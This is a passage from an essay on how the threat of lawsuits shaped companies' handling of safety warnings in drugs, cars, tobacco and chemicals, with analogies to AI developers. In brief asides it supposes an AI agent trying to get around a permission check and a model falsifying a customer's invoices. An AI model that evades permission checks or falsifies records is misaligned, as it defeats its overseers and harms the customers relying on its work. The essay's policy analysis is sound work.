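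The public learned of Avandia's heart risk in May 2007, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials and found 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking the drug. They relied largely on results that GSK had posted on its website. GSK had agreed to post its trial results in 2004 to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general over the antidepressant Paxil. The settlement cost the company only $2.5 million, but it also let outsiders check GSK's other drugs.

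Doctors cut back on prescribing Avandia before regulators restricted it. Its yearly sales fell from about $3 billion in 2006 to about $1.2 billion in 2009, while GSK was still defending the drug. In September 2010 European regulators suspended it and the FDA restricted it to patients with few alternatives. By then GSK faced many thousands of injury claims, but it had not withdrawn the drug.

Independent experts later re-examined a large trial and did not find more heart attacks on Avandia than on standard treatment, and in November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. The heart attack risk that caused the scandal now looks smaller than it did in 2007, and may not exist. Avandia does raise the risk of heart failure, and that was never seriously disputed.

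GSK's decision to keep selling Avandia therefore looks better in hindsight than it did in 2010, but its handling of the data does not. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to give the FDA some of its safety data on the drug, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs. Even when a company is right that a warning sign is a false alarm, it should not withhold it from the people who would check. AI developers will often be in this position, since many odd test results turn out to mean little.

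### Bendectin

Bendectin is the clearest case of lawsuits stopping a drug, though it was probably safe. Merrell Dow sold it for nausea in pregnancy, and more than 30 million women took it between 1956 and 1983. Parents of children with birth defects began to sue in the 1970s. A few percent of all babies have a birth defect, so many thousands of children born to users would have had one even if the drug was harmless. An FDA panel reviewed the studies in 1980 and found no good evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects.

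Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin in June 1983, saying it could no longer afford the legal and insurance costs. It later won nearly all the cases. Birth defects did not become rarer after the withdrawal, but more women went to the hospital with severe pregnancy sickness. In 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name, Diclegis.

Legal defense costs can make a drug unprofitable even if it is harmless and the company wins every lawsuit. Suppose a drug earns $10 million a year before legal costs and draws 300 lawsuits a year, each of which costs $50,000 to defend. The company spends $15 million on lawyers, so it loses $5 million a year and should stop selling the drug.

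Revenue helps explain why Merrell Dow stopped selling its drug and Merck and Bayer did not. Vioxx earned enough for Merck to absorb thousands of claims over a real danger. Bendectin earned too little to cover the claims against it, even though the danger was probably imaginary. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will drop a minor product that attracts lawsuits, such as a free chatbot for new parents, much more readily than a coding agent that brings in most of their revenue.

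*Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (Garber, 1993), based partly on interviews at three large drug companies, found that liability had led firms to withdraw other products besides Bendectin that doctors generally thought beneficial. It also found that liability had encouraged safer designs for medical devices. In 2002 the drug maker Wyeth decided to keep Norplant, a contraceptive implant, off the market although tests had supported its effectiveness, according to a newspaper report cited by Mondaq. Lawyers who defend companies like to cite such cases, and Wyeth may also have had commercial reasons.

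Courts have since made cases like those over Bendectin harder to bring. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Bendectin case, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony away from juries. This protects companies from weak claims but also makes it harder for the first victims of a new danger to sue successfully, because few good studies exist at that point.

### How long withdrawals take

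Four famous drugs are a poor sample, partly because companies rarely become famous for stopping at the first bad sign. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied a wider sample in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn over side effects since 1950, and for the first published report of the side effect that led to each withdrawal.

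The median delay from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, though a quarter took eight years or longer. Merck's and Bayer's delays were ordinary by this standard, since Merck withdrew its drug about four and a half years after the VIGOR results and Bayer a little over three years after its first cluster of cases.

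Some of this delay is reasonable. A first report may describe a single patient who would have fallen ill anyway, and withdrawing every drug after its first report would remove many good medicines. Companies and regulators often acted on weak evidence. In 71 percent of the withdrawals, the best evidence came from case reports rather than controlled studies. The list also leaves out drugs that turned out to be safe after an alarming report.

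Over the decades, doctors published the first report of a drug's problems sooner after its launch. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time from that report to withdrawal did not consistently shrink, and drugs whose problems were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

Delays in withdrawing drugs did not differ significantly between Europe and North America. American drug makers face many more injury lawsuits than European ones, so if liability greatly sped up or slowed down withdrawals, one might expect the delays to differ. The comparison is only a rough test, because the same companies sell on both continents, a lawsuit in Texas can affect a decision in Germany, and "North America" here includes many countries besides the United States. The result is consistent with liability having a modest effect, or with it speeding up some withdrawals and slowing down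 others.

Manufacturers sometimes withdraw products quickly. Psaty and colleagues describe a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in children. Between September 1998 and July 1999, doctors reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checked the reports against better data and recommended postponing the vaccine. The manufacturer stopped selling it in October 1999, about a year after the first reports. Fear of damages is unlikely to explain the withdrawal, because a federal compensation program largely shields American vaccine makers from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. The CDC, an outside body, had already told doctors to wait, which left little market for the vaccine.

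### What liability added

No outside body was watching Baycol closely. Psaty and colleagues note that Congress had barred the FDA from spending the fees it collected from drug companies on monitoring drugs after approval, and that companies had not started more than half of the follow-up studies they had promised. Public Citizen, a consumer group, pointed out that the FDA could neither order a drug recall nor fine companies for breaking its rules. Congress has since given the agency more power to demand studies and label changes. But during the Vioxx and Baycol years, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to stop selling a drug, much as AI developers now decide whether to withdraw a system.

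Two decades after his first study, Steven Garber, an economist at the research institute RAND, examined six large waves of drug lawsuits, including those over Vioxx and Baycol, in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (Garber 2013). He concludes that nobody can say whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs. Almost all of the plausible cases in which liability took a drug off the market or raised its price date from before 1990, so Bendectin may not be typical of later cases. But drugs continued to cause mass injuries through the 1990s and 2000s, so any deterrence from the earlier lawsuits was not enough to prevent them.

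Some scholars doubt that drug makers face much liability. *(Almost) No Bad Drugs* (Bernstein, 2020) describes near-total immunity from product liability for pharmaceuticals in the United States. Merck's $4.85 billion settlement shows that the immunity is incomplete, though Merck had won most of the cases that went to trial. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) argues that exempting activities the FDA already regulates from liability could be more efficient. This argument is stronger for testing before approval, which the FDA supervises closely, than for how companies respond to bad news afterward.

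Garber thinks liability does some good by making companies pay when they fail to give safety information to the FDA and doctors, which tends to discourage such failures. He is more critical of how it encourages companies to protect themselves with long, detailed warnings that change little, as happened with Baycol and gemfibrozil. He also criticizes the vague standards for punitive damages, which leave companies unsure what conduct would keep them safe.

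Lawsuits also revealed much of what is now known about these drugs. Ross's team got its trial data through litigation, and *Bayer is forced to release documents over withdrawal of cerivastatin* (Marwick, 2003) reported that a damages case had made Bayer release confidential documents about Baycol for the first time. These disclosures came too late for the patients who had taken either drug, but doctors, regulators and other drug makers could see from them which warning signs a company had discounted and how it had justified doing so.

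## How carmakers responded to early warnings

Carmakers had less freedom than drug companies did in the Vioxx and Baycol years. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, within five working days, and NHTSA can order a recall. General Motors still took about 20 months to report a deadly fault in its ignition switches after some of its staff identified it. The report came about 12 years after an engineer approved the switch, knowing it had failed its tests.

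Most of what outsiders know about the delay comes from two investigations. GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas, whose firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas summarized the findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). He later represented GM in its criminal case, so his account is not fully independent. Federal prosecutors produced the other account, a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM admitted that those facts were true.

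### A safety defect treated as an inconvenience

The ignition switch was too easy to turn. A knock from the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then died, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch was weaker than GM's specification required. Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of it, approved it anyway, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell." Fortune (2014) reports Valukas's finding that DeGiorgio told nobody the part was below specification, though a GM report from July 2001 had also noted the weakness.

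GM customers complained about stalling almost as soon as the first cars went on sale. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Chevrolet Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch the car off. GM told the press that it did not consider this a safety issue. Its engineers saw the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience," according to Valukas's report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014).

That label changed how GM judged the possible repairs. A carmaker has to fix a safety defect, but it can decide whether fixing an inconvenience is worth the cost. Engineers rejected several repairs in March 2005 because none offered "an acceptable business case." GM also turned down a new key head that would have made the stalls much rarer for less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance objected that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that cost should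 not matter, but he was overruled.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) puts the eventual American recall at 2.19 million cars. Fitting the cheap key to all of them would have cost less than $2.2 million, and GM later paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over one death. In the inequality from the first section, S was tiny and the damages were large, but the engineers' estimate of h, the chance of serious harm, was far too low. Larger damages would have done little to change their decision while they thought the fault was only a nuisance.

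Valukas found that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped. Other GM employees had understood the connection by 2001. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputes that GM misjudged the stalls innocently. It wrote to Valukas that GM's senior managers had treated stalling as a safety defect in other cars, and that he had ignored reports of deaths and injuries from as early as 2004.

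In late 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin about the ignition switch. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting the attention of the regulator, NHTSA. Dealers who searched for that word would not have found it. Under the bulletin, customers who complained could get a small plastic insert for their keys, and about 430 received one over the next nine years.

### Warnings that stayed in the files

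In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Investigators later spent years wondering why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures when their switches were supposedly the same.

People outside GM identified the danger first. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt crash in Wisconsin in October 2006, a state trooper concluded that the ignition had slipped and disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University independently reached the same conclusion in 2007. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM had the trooper's report in its files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches recalled seeing it until 2014.

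NHTSA missed the connection too. Cho and colleagues recount that the agency considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but saw no clear trend in the complaints. The House Energy and Commerce Committee blames the agency for several missed opportunities in *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). GM would therefore have had to begin an early recall voluntarily.

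### What GM's lawyers did

GM's lawyers had better information than its product engineers, because the families of crash victims were suing. In December 2009 a 25-year-old nursing student died in Tennessee when her Cobalt's airbags failed. By early 2011 a GM engineer had explained to the legal staff that the airbags had failed because the ignition was off. The case carried a risk of punitive damages, and GM settled it three months later but left the cars on the road.

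The lawsuits had some effect inside GM, because claims from victims led directly to the first serious inquiry into the airbag failures. The lawyer who handled airbag claims grew worried and, unusually, arranged a meeting with the safety investigators in July 2011. GM then assigned an investigator, but he had made little progress by March 2012, when the lawyer called another meeting.

Two weeks later, engineers examining a Cobalt in a salvage yard noticed how easily its key turned. They sent someone to a bait shop for scales for weighing fish, to measure the force needed to turn it. Tests with better equipment confirmed the problem in May 2012, and from then on GM's safety director and one of its senior lawyers knew that the ignition switch could disable airbags.

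At GM, only a committee of three vice presidents could order a recall, and cases normally went through several lower committees first. The people investigating the switch kept it out of that process for another year and a half. They wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts, and a full explanation of why later cars were unaffected. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch, and GM certified that the cars' ignition systems had passed inspection.

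In July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* cites GM's chairman as saying that top executives learned of the problem only after the recall decision in January 2014.

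Valukas criticized GM's legal department, and Insurance Journal (2014) lists the department's failure to heed warnings about punitive damages among the main findings. *A Failure to Start*, published in the company lawyers' magazine ACC Docket, defends the department. GM received hundreds or thousands of claims a year about every part of its cars, so a slow rise in ignition claims could easily look like chance. Junior lawyers were also reluctant to raise what might seem an ordinary recall while GM was struggling to survive the financial crisis. This defense is fair for the years before 2011 but much weaker afterward, because by then the lawyers had seen the pattern and called meetings about it.

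### The lawsuit that exposed the part change

Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, asked GM whether it had ever changed the ignition switch. GM denied making any change that would affect how easily the key turned.

On April 29, 2013, Cooper questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of two switches. The plunger that held the key in place was much shorter in Melton's switch than in one from a later Cobalt. DeGiorgio said he knew of no change that would explain this. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. He later acknowledged that he must have been responsible for it.

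GM's investigators now had the explanation they had been waiting for, but the Melton lawsuit also slowed them down. A GM lawyer hired an outside expert to examine the switches for the case, and the safety investigator paused his own work until the expert had finished. That June, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when the airbag in his Cobalt failed.

In July GM's outside lawyers urged it to settle, warning that Cooper could argue convincingly that GM had known of the defect for nine years and done essentially nothing. GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million at the end of August. ABA Journal reports that the family later reopened the case and settled again on undisclosed terms.

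In October 2013, the supplier sent GM documents confirming the change, and the switch finally entered the formal recall process on November 5. GM then took 87 days to decide on a recall, although it told NHTSA on November 7 that its recall decisions in 2012 had taken an average of 13 days from that stage.

GM announced the first recall in February 2014 and expanded it several times. According to Bloomberg (2015), the recall eventually covered 2.59 million cars, and the fault was linked to at least 124 deaths. GM acknowledged only 15. The larger figure comes from claims accepted by a compensation fund GM set up, which required less proof than a court would.

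GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the legal maximum for failing to report the defect on time. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges of wire fraud and hiding the defect from the regulator. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals. The criminal penalty equaled about two days of GM's revenue but was large compared with the cost of a recall. *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (McDonald 2009) cites an NHTSA estimate that a recall costs a carmaker about $100 per car, so recalling 2.59 million cars would cost about $260 million. Including $625 million set aside for victims, GM paid or reserved about $1.56 billion, or six times the estimated cost of the recall.

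People still disagree about whether GM covered up the defect. Cooper says it did, but a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new work, blames a slow bureaucracy that passed the evidence around without reaching a decision. The facts GM admitted support the bureaucratic explanation for most of the period before 2012, except for the missing word in the bulletin and the unchanged part number. They support a cover-up better after May 2012, when staff who knew about the danger were giving NHTSA misleading assurances about how quickly GM handled defects.

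### Words to avoid and meetings without notes

GM had learned from earlier lawsuits how much damage an internal document could do. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, had estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost GM $2.40 per car. Lawyers for burn victims later obtained his memo, along with a note in which a GM lawyer had worried that they might. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge cut the award to about $1.2 billion.

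In January 2008 GM showed some of its engineers slides about how to write safely. NHTSA attached the slides to its 2014 order, and ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* lists several of the replacement wordings suggested in them.

| Word to avoid | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| problem | issue, condition, matter |
| safety | has potential safety implications |
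| defect | does not perform to design |
| bad | below specification |

The slides also warned against using "deathtrap," "rolling sarcophagus," "Corvair-like" and "you're toast." Some of the advice was sensible, because an engineer can do more with a report that the wipers run for a few seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes than with a complaint that the car is scary. But the slides listed "This is a safety and security issue" as an unhelpful comment, although GM's legal duty to report a fault depended on whether it was a safety issue.

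Some employees went further and took no notes at critical safety meetings. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that they did this because they believed GM's lawyers did not want notes. He also found no clear attendance records for many meetings, which made it harder to work out who had known what.

The slides may have made the original mistake harder to correct, but they can't have caused it, because engineers had classified the stalls as an inconvenience three years before. At an AI company with similar rules, an engineer might record an agent's attempt to get around a permission check as "unexpected tool use," and an executive reading a summary would have no reason to stop the release.

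NHTSA's order required GM to disavow this kind of advice in its training. It also barred GM from delaying a recall decision on the grounds that it had not yet found the exact cause or a repair, which had been its main reasons for waiting.

### Toyota and Takata

Toyota's managers knew more about the danger than GM's did. Some Toyota cars accelerated unintentionally because a floor mat trapped the pedal or the pedal itself stuck. Prosecutors found that Toyota had known of a problem in 2007 but had not properly reported it to NHTSA. That year Toyota persuaded the agency to accept a recall of 55,000 floor mats. In an internal presentation, it later put the savings from limiting the recall this way at more than $100 million. In August 2009 four people died near San Diego in a Lexus whose pedal had caught on a mat.

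Toyota recalled more than eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010, and in 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge. If that penalty was its only concern, risking it to save $100 million made financial sense as long as the chance of paying was below about 8 percent. In the cover-up model described earlier, Cho and colleagues put the chance at 5 percent.

From about 2000, the Japanese airbag supplier Takata gave carmakers falsified test data about its inflators, which could explode in a crash and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for victims. It filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

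The $850 million was less than $13 for each of the roughly 67 million inflators under recall in the United States alone, so carmakers had to pay most of the replacement costs. Takata is therefore an example of the judgment-proof problem. The case also shows how much a company depends on its supplier's honesty. A business that deploys an AI agent may be in the same position if it relies on the developer's own safety tests.

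### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known story about a carmaker and liability is partly wrong. In that story, Ford chose not to fix the Pinto's fuel tank because it calculated that paying for burn deaths in court would cost less than spending $11 a car on the fix.

The memo behind the story compares a cost of $137 million with a benefit of $49.5 million, valuing each life at $200,000. But Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, pointed out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote it for NHTSA to oppose a proposed rule about fuel leaks in rollover crashes, not the rear-end crashes that made the Pinto notorious. The figures covered about 12.5 million new cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, not just Pintos. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA, and the memo did not estimate what Ford would owe in lawsuits.

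Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, although its record in rear-end fires was somewhat worse. That does not clear Ford, because its own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak in fairly slow collisions. Another document, which the jury did see, recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting two years to add fuel-tank protection across Ford's range.

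In 1978 that jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when he was badly burned in a Pinto in 1972. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the lower figure in 1981. The reduced award was about a sixth of the saving in the document, but Ford faced many other Pinto lawsuits, so its total bill was larger. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in June 1978, four months after the verdict and shortly after NHTSA made an initial finding that the tank was defective. It is unclear from the timing whether the verdict or the finding did more to prompt the recall.

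### Evidence from many recalls

Scandals are a biased sample of recalls, so studies of ordinary recalls are useful. In *Why Do Automakers Initiate Recalls?*, Colak and Bray (2019) modeled recalls as a game between carmakers and the regulator and estimated the model from data. According to Cho and colleagues, the main result is that carmakers recall cars to avoid consumer complaints rather than government orders.

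This result gives the optimists some support, because it suggests that carmakers often act without an order. But an unhappy customer can ask for a free repair, buy a different brand next time or sue, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of liability. GM's switch also drew many complaints, and GM responded with a bulletin and a plastic insert.

Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, compared recalls that carmakers began with those that NHTSA prompted. The NHTSA-prompted recalls tended to involve more cars and older models. Carmakers have the most reason to resist such recalls, since each additional car adds to the repair bill and an older model has more past victims.

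In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, Eilert and colleagues (2017) studied 381 cases from 1999 to 2012 and found that carmakers' share prices fell more when they took longer to recall, which could encourage them to act sooner. But carmakers took longer when the problem was more severe. Some of that extra time may go into harder investigations, but if fear of damages were speeding up recalls, one would expect carmakers to act faster on severe problems.

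An earlier study by Nicholas Rupp suggests the opposite about investors. He compared carmakers' share prices just before and after the Wall Street Journal reported a recall, using recalls from 1973 to 1998. According to McDonald, a lawyer for Volkswagen's American company, Rupp found that carmakers with the best credit ratings lost an average of $42.8 million in market value, but that recalls following an NHTSA investigation cost shareholders no more than voluntary ones. McDonald suggests that carmakers might therefore do well to fight the agency over recalls.

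That advice relies on a weak comparison, because NHTSA announces its investigations and investors may have marked down the shares long before newspapers reported the recall. Rupp also found slightly larger losses for recalls of older cars, which he attributed to the greater threat of liability. This fits Ben-Shahar's argument that a recall becomes more expensive as past sales build up.

### Finding defects and preventing them

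Lawsuits have done more to expose dangerous cars than to make carmakers act early. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation's Safety Role; Auto Recalls and Beyond* (2019) summarizes research by the legal scholar Conor Dwyer Reynolds on recalls that followed lawsuits, including those over GM's switches and Takata's airbags. Reynolds found that victims' lawyers had uncovered defects that regulators did not know about or had underestimated, and that recalls after litigation were on average four times larger than others.

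The center campaigns for easier access to the courts, and the size difference may partly reflect lawyers' preference for defects that affect many people. But the Melton case supports the center's main point. Cooper had a reason to pay for an expert and the legal power to question GM's engineer, while NHTSA had twice decided not to investigate.

The Cobalt case also suggests that the threat of lawsuits is not enough. GM had already faced a multibillion-dollar verdict over the Malibu, and its own lawyers had warned of punitive damages over the Cobalt almost three years before the recall. But GM could settle each case without fixing the cars, and confidential settlements kept other families from learning what earlier plaintiffs had found.

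Old and new switches were both easy to obtain, so Cooper's expert could open them and compare the parts. Someone suing an AI company might not be able to make a similar comparison. If the developer replaces a faulty model on its own servers, a customer whose invoices the model falsified can no longer test the old version. The customer's lawyer would have to get it from the developer, which might not have kept a copy.

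## What lawsuits do to a firm's research and records

The threat of lawsuits can make a company look harder for danger, or make it stop looking because its findings can become evidence. Cigarette makers, a chemical company and the victims of cyberattacks mostly responded by looking less or writing less down. American anesthesiologists looked harder, but under conditions that AI developers only partly share.

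### Studies that companies ended

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain in the same way without straining the heart. According to *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, his team tested several hundred compounds and found one that looked promising.

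To judge the substitutes, the team first had to measure the appeal of nicotine itself. Rats that could inject themselves with nicotine by pressing a lever kept pressing it. They stopped when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks nicotine in the brain, but not when they got one that blocks it only in the rest of the body. A scientific journal accepted a paper on these results, but in July 1983 DeNoble's managers made him withdraw it. Lawyers had arrived earlier that year and spent about six months copying the laboratory's files. The managers said this was because the industry was under threat of litigation. In November the company's president watched a rat press the lever and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

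On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that he was told the work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation." No American tobacco company had yet paid damages to a smoker, so the prospect of losing a case seems to have been enough to close the laboratory. Closing it also ended its search for a less harmful cigarette.

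DeNoble was reporting what his managers told him, and he had fallen out with the company. When his paper became public in 1994, Philip Morris denied that it had found nicotine addictive or suppressed the results, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The company also said that DeNoble had published other nicotine studies, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. But he testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one study, which found that rats behaved normally once they stopped receiving nicotine. That result helped the industry argue that nicotine was not addictive.

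A federal court later reached a broader conclusion that supports his account. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 finding that over about fifty years various tobacco companies suppressed, concealed and ended research, partly to protect themselves in lawsuits and partly to avoid regulation. Lawyers also helped choose which outside scientists the industry paid, according to *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which drew on leaked documents from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson.

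Philip Morris remained interested in some kinds of nicotine research. DeNoble's team found that rats worked harder for nicotine when it came with acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, and a colleague found that the amounts of the two in a cigarette predicted its sales. Executives asked for the most effective ratio of the two chemicals. They also considered moving this work to Switzerland, a university or a nominally independent laboratory, because they worried about how it would look if it became public. Fear of exposure therefore affected where the company did its research, as well as whether it did any.

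Critics accuse Meta, which owns Instagram, of similar conduct. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research that included a slide saying Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

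In 2025, former Meta researchers told the US Senate that company lawyers began screening studies of children in virtual reality after the leak, and altered or blocked some of them. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Those approvals would show that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed or blocked any of it. Plaintiffs separately alleged that Meta had abandoned a 2020 study after it found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta said the study was flawed because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. That study ended before the leak, so the leak can't be the reason it ended.

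Plaintiffs have relied heavily on Meta's own research. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge upheld the March 2026 verdict for a young woman who said the platforms had addicted her as a child. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August it agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle another major case and to add protections for teenagers, according to The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026). The maximum payment is roughly a month of Meta's revenue. These cases could lead executives at other firms to fix the problems their researchers find or to employ fewer researchers.

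### A study to begin after the lawsuit

DuPont chose not to start some research. The chemical company used a substance called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 it knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, built up in human blood and had reached the tap water of nearby towns. Its executives considered three options: stop using PFOA, pay for equipment to reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They carried on and more than doubled production.

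Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used documents released in litigation to work out what each option was worth. In 1984 dollars, their estimates are:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors | At least $369 million |
| Cost of an incinerator to reduce the pollution | $18.8 million |
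| What DuPont later paid in settlements and fines | About $100 million |

The incinerator was the best choice for society. DuPont saved $18.8 million by not building it, which is S in the inequality from the first section. For DuPont, building it was worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay was above 19 percent (18.8 ÷ 100).

Delay accounts for much of this result. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, but almost all of it at least twenty years after the decision. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984. At that rate, a $670 million settlement in 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984. If the whole $1.1 billion had been due at once, a 2 percent chance of paying it would have justified the incinerator.

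Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's chance of being caught must have looked smaller than 19 percent, because the company was caught only through a series of unlikely events. A corporate defense lawyer took a farming family's case. Company lawyers wrote candid e-mails without realizing that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's supreme court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical checks. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a huge health study. If each event had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

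This argument is weaker than it seems, because DuPont could have been caught another way. Its supplier, 3M, also knew about the danger, and another lawyer might have won with different evidence. The 19 percent figure also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If executives had expected that damage to cost another $100 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 9 percent. Still, the calculation shows that polluting can be profitable even when a company expects to pay a large sum for it.

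The executives may not have known how much harm they were doing. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence of a conscious decision to hurt people. DuPont could have tried to find out in 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, but executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

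DuPont had looked more closely at its own workers. In 1981 it checked the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA and found that two had birth defects of the eyes or nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit. It did not warn the authorities or the neighbors. It may have treated workers and neighbors differently because a sick worker would know she had handled PFOA, while the neighbors had never heard of it.

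Regulation and reputation failed, as liability did, because DuPont held most of the information. A 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals already in use only if it had evidence of substantial risk, and that evidence was in companies' files. When the EPA offered in 1991 to reduce penalties for late reports, chemical companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. The national press took little notice of PFOA until 2003. By then, 19 of the 29 people who had been on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired.

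For years, the threat of lawsuits discouraged DuPont from researching PFOA's effects, but a lawsuit eventually funded better research outside the company. As part of a settlement, DuPont agreed to let an independent panel of scientists study the chemical. The plaintiffs' lawyers offered residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and about 65,000 took part. In 2012 the panel linked PFOA to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, but the findings came too late for many residents.

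### Investigations without reports

After a cyberattack, a company usually has to investigate to get the attackers out and its systems working again, but its lawyers can limit what the investigators write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. None of the 23 lawyers always wanted a final written report on how the attackers got in, and about half normally told the investigators not to write one.

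American lawyers often run these investigations because communications made for legal advice, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, are usually exempt from discovery. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about three quarters of his cases produced a written report before that ruling, and at most a quarter did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, because a report would have to list all the mistakes.

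Some lawyers also tell investigators not to recommend improvements, or restrict which of the client's own staff can see the findings. Insurers and regulators often get nothing in writing, so they can't compare attacks to learn which defenses work. The worst cases may leave the fewest written records. One lawyer said he would ask for a full report if an attack had affected nobody, because no one would demand to see it. Another preferred not to put very bad findings in writing, much like the GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings.

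Schwarcz and colleagues point out that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. Lawyers also benefit from emphasizing secrecy, since it keeps them in charge of investigations. But the reported change after the Capital One ruling is fairly good evidence that the risk of disclosure matters, because the companies' need to understand the attacks had not changed.

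### Doctors who studied the claims against them

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists made up about 3 percent of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for about 11 percent of malpractice payments. Their premiums were rising fast. Starting in 1985, their professional society sent volunteer doctors to insurers' offices to read the files of closed claims (those that had ended in a payment or a dismissal). The volunteers recorded each injury on a standard form, without names, and the society pooled the results.

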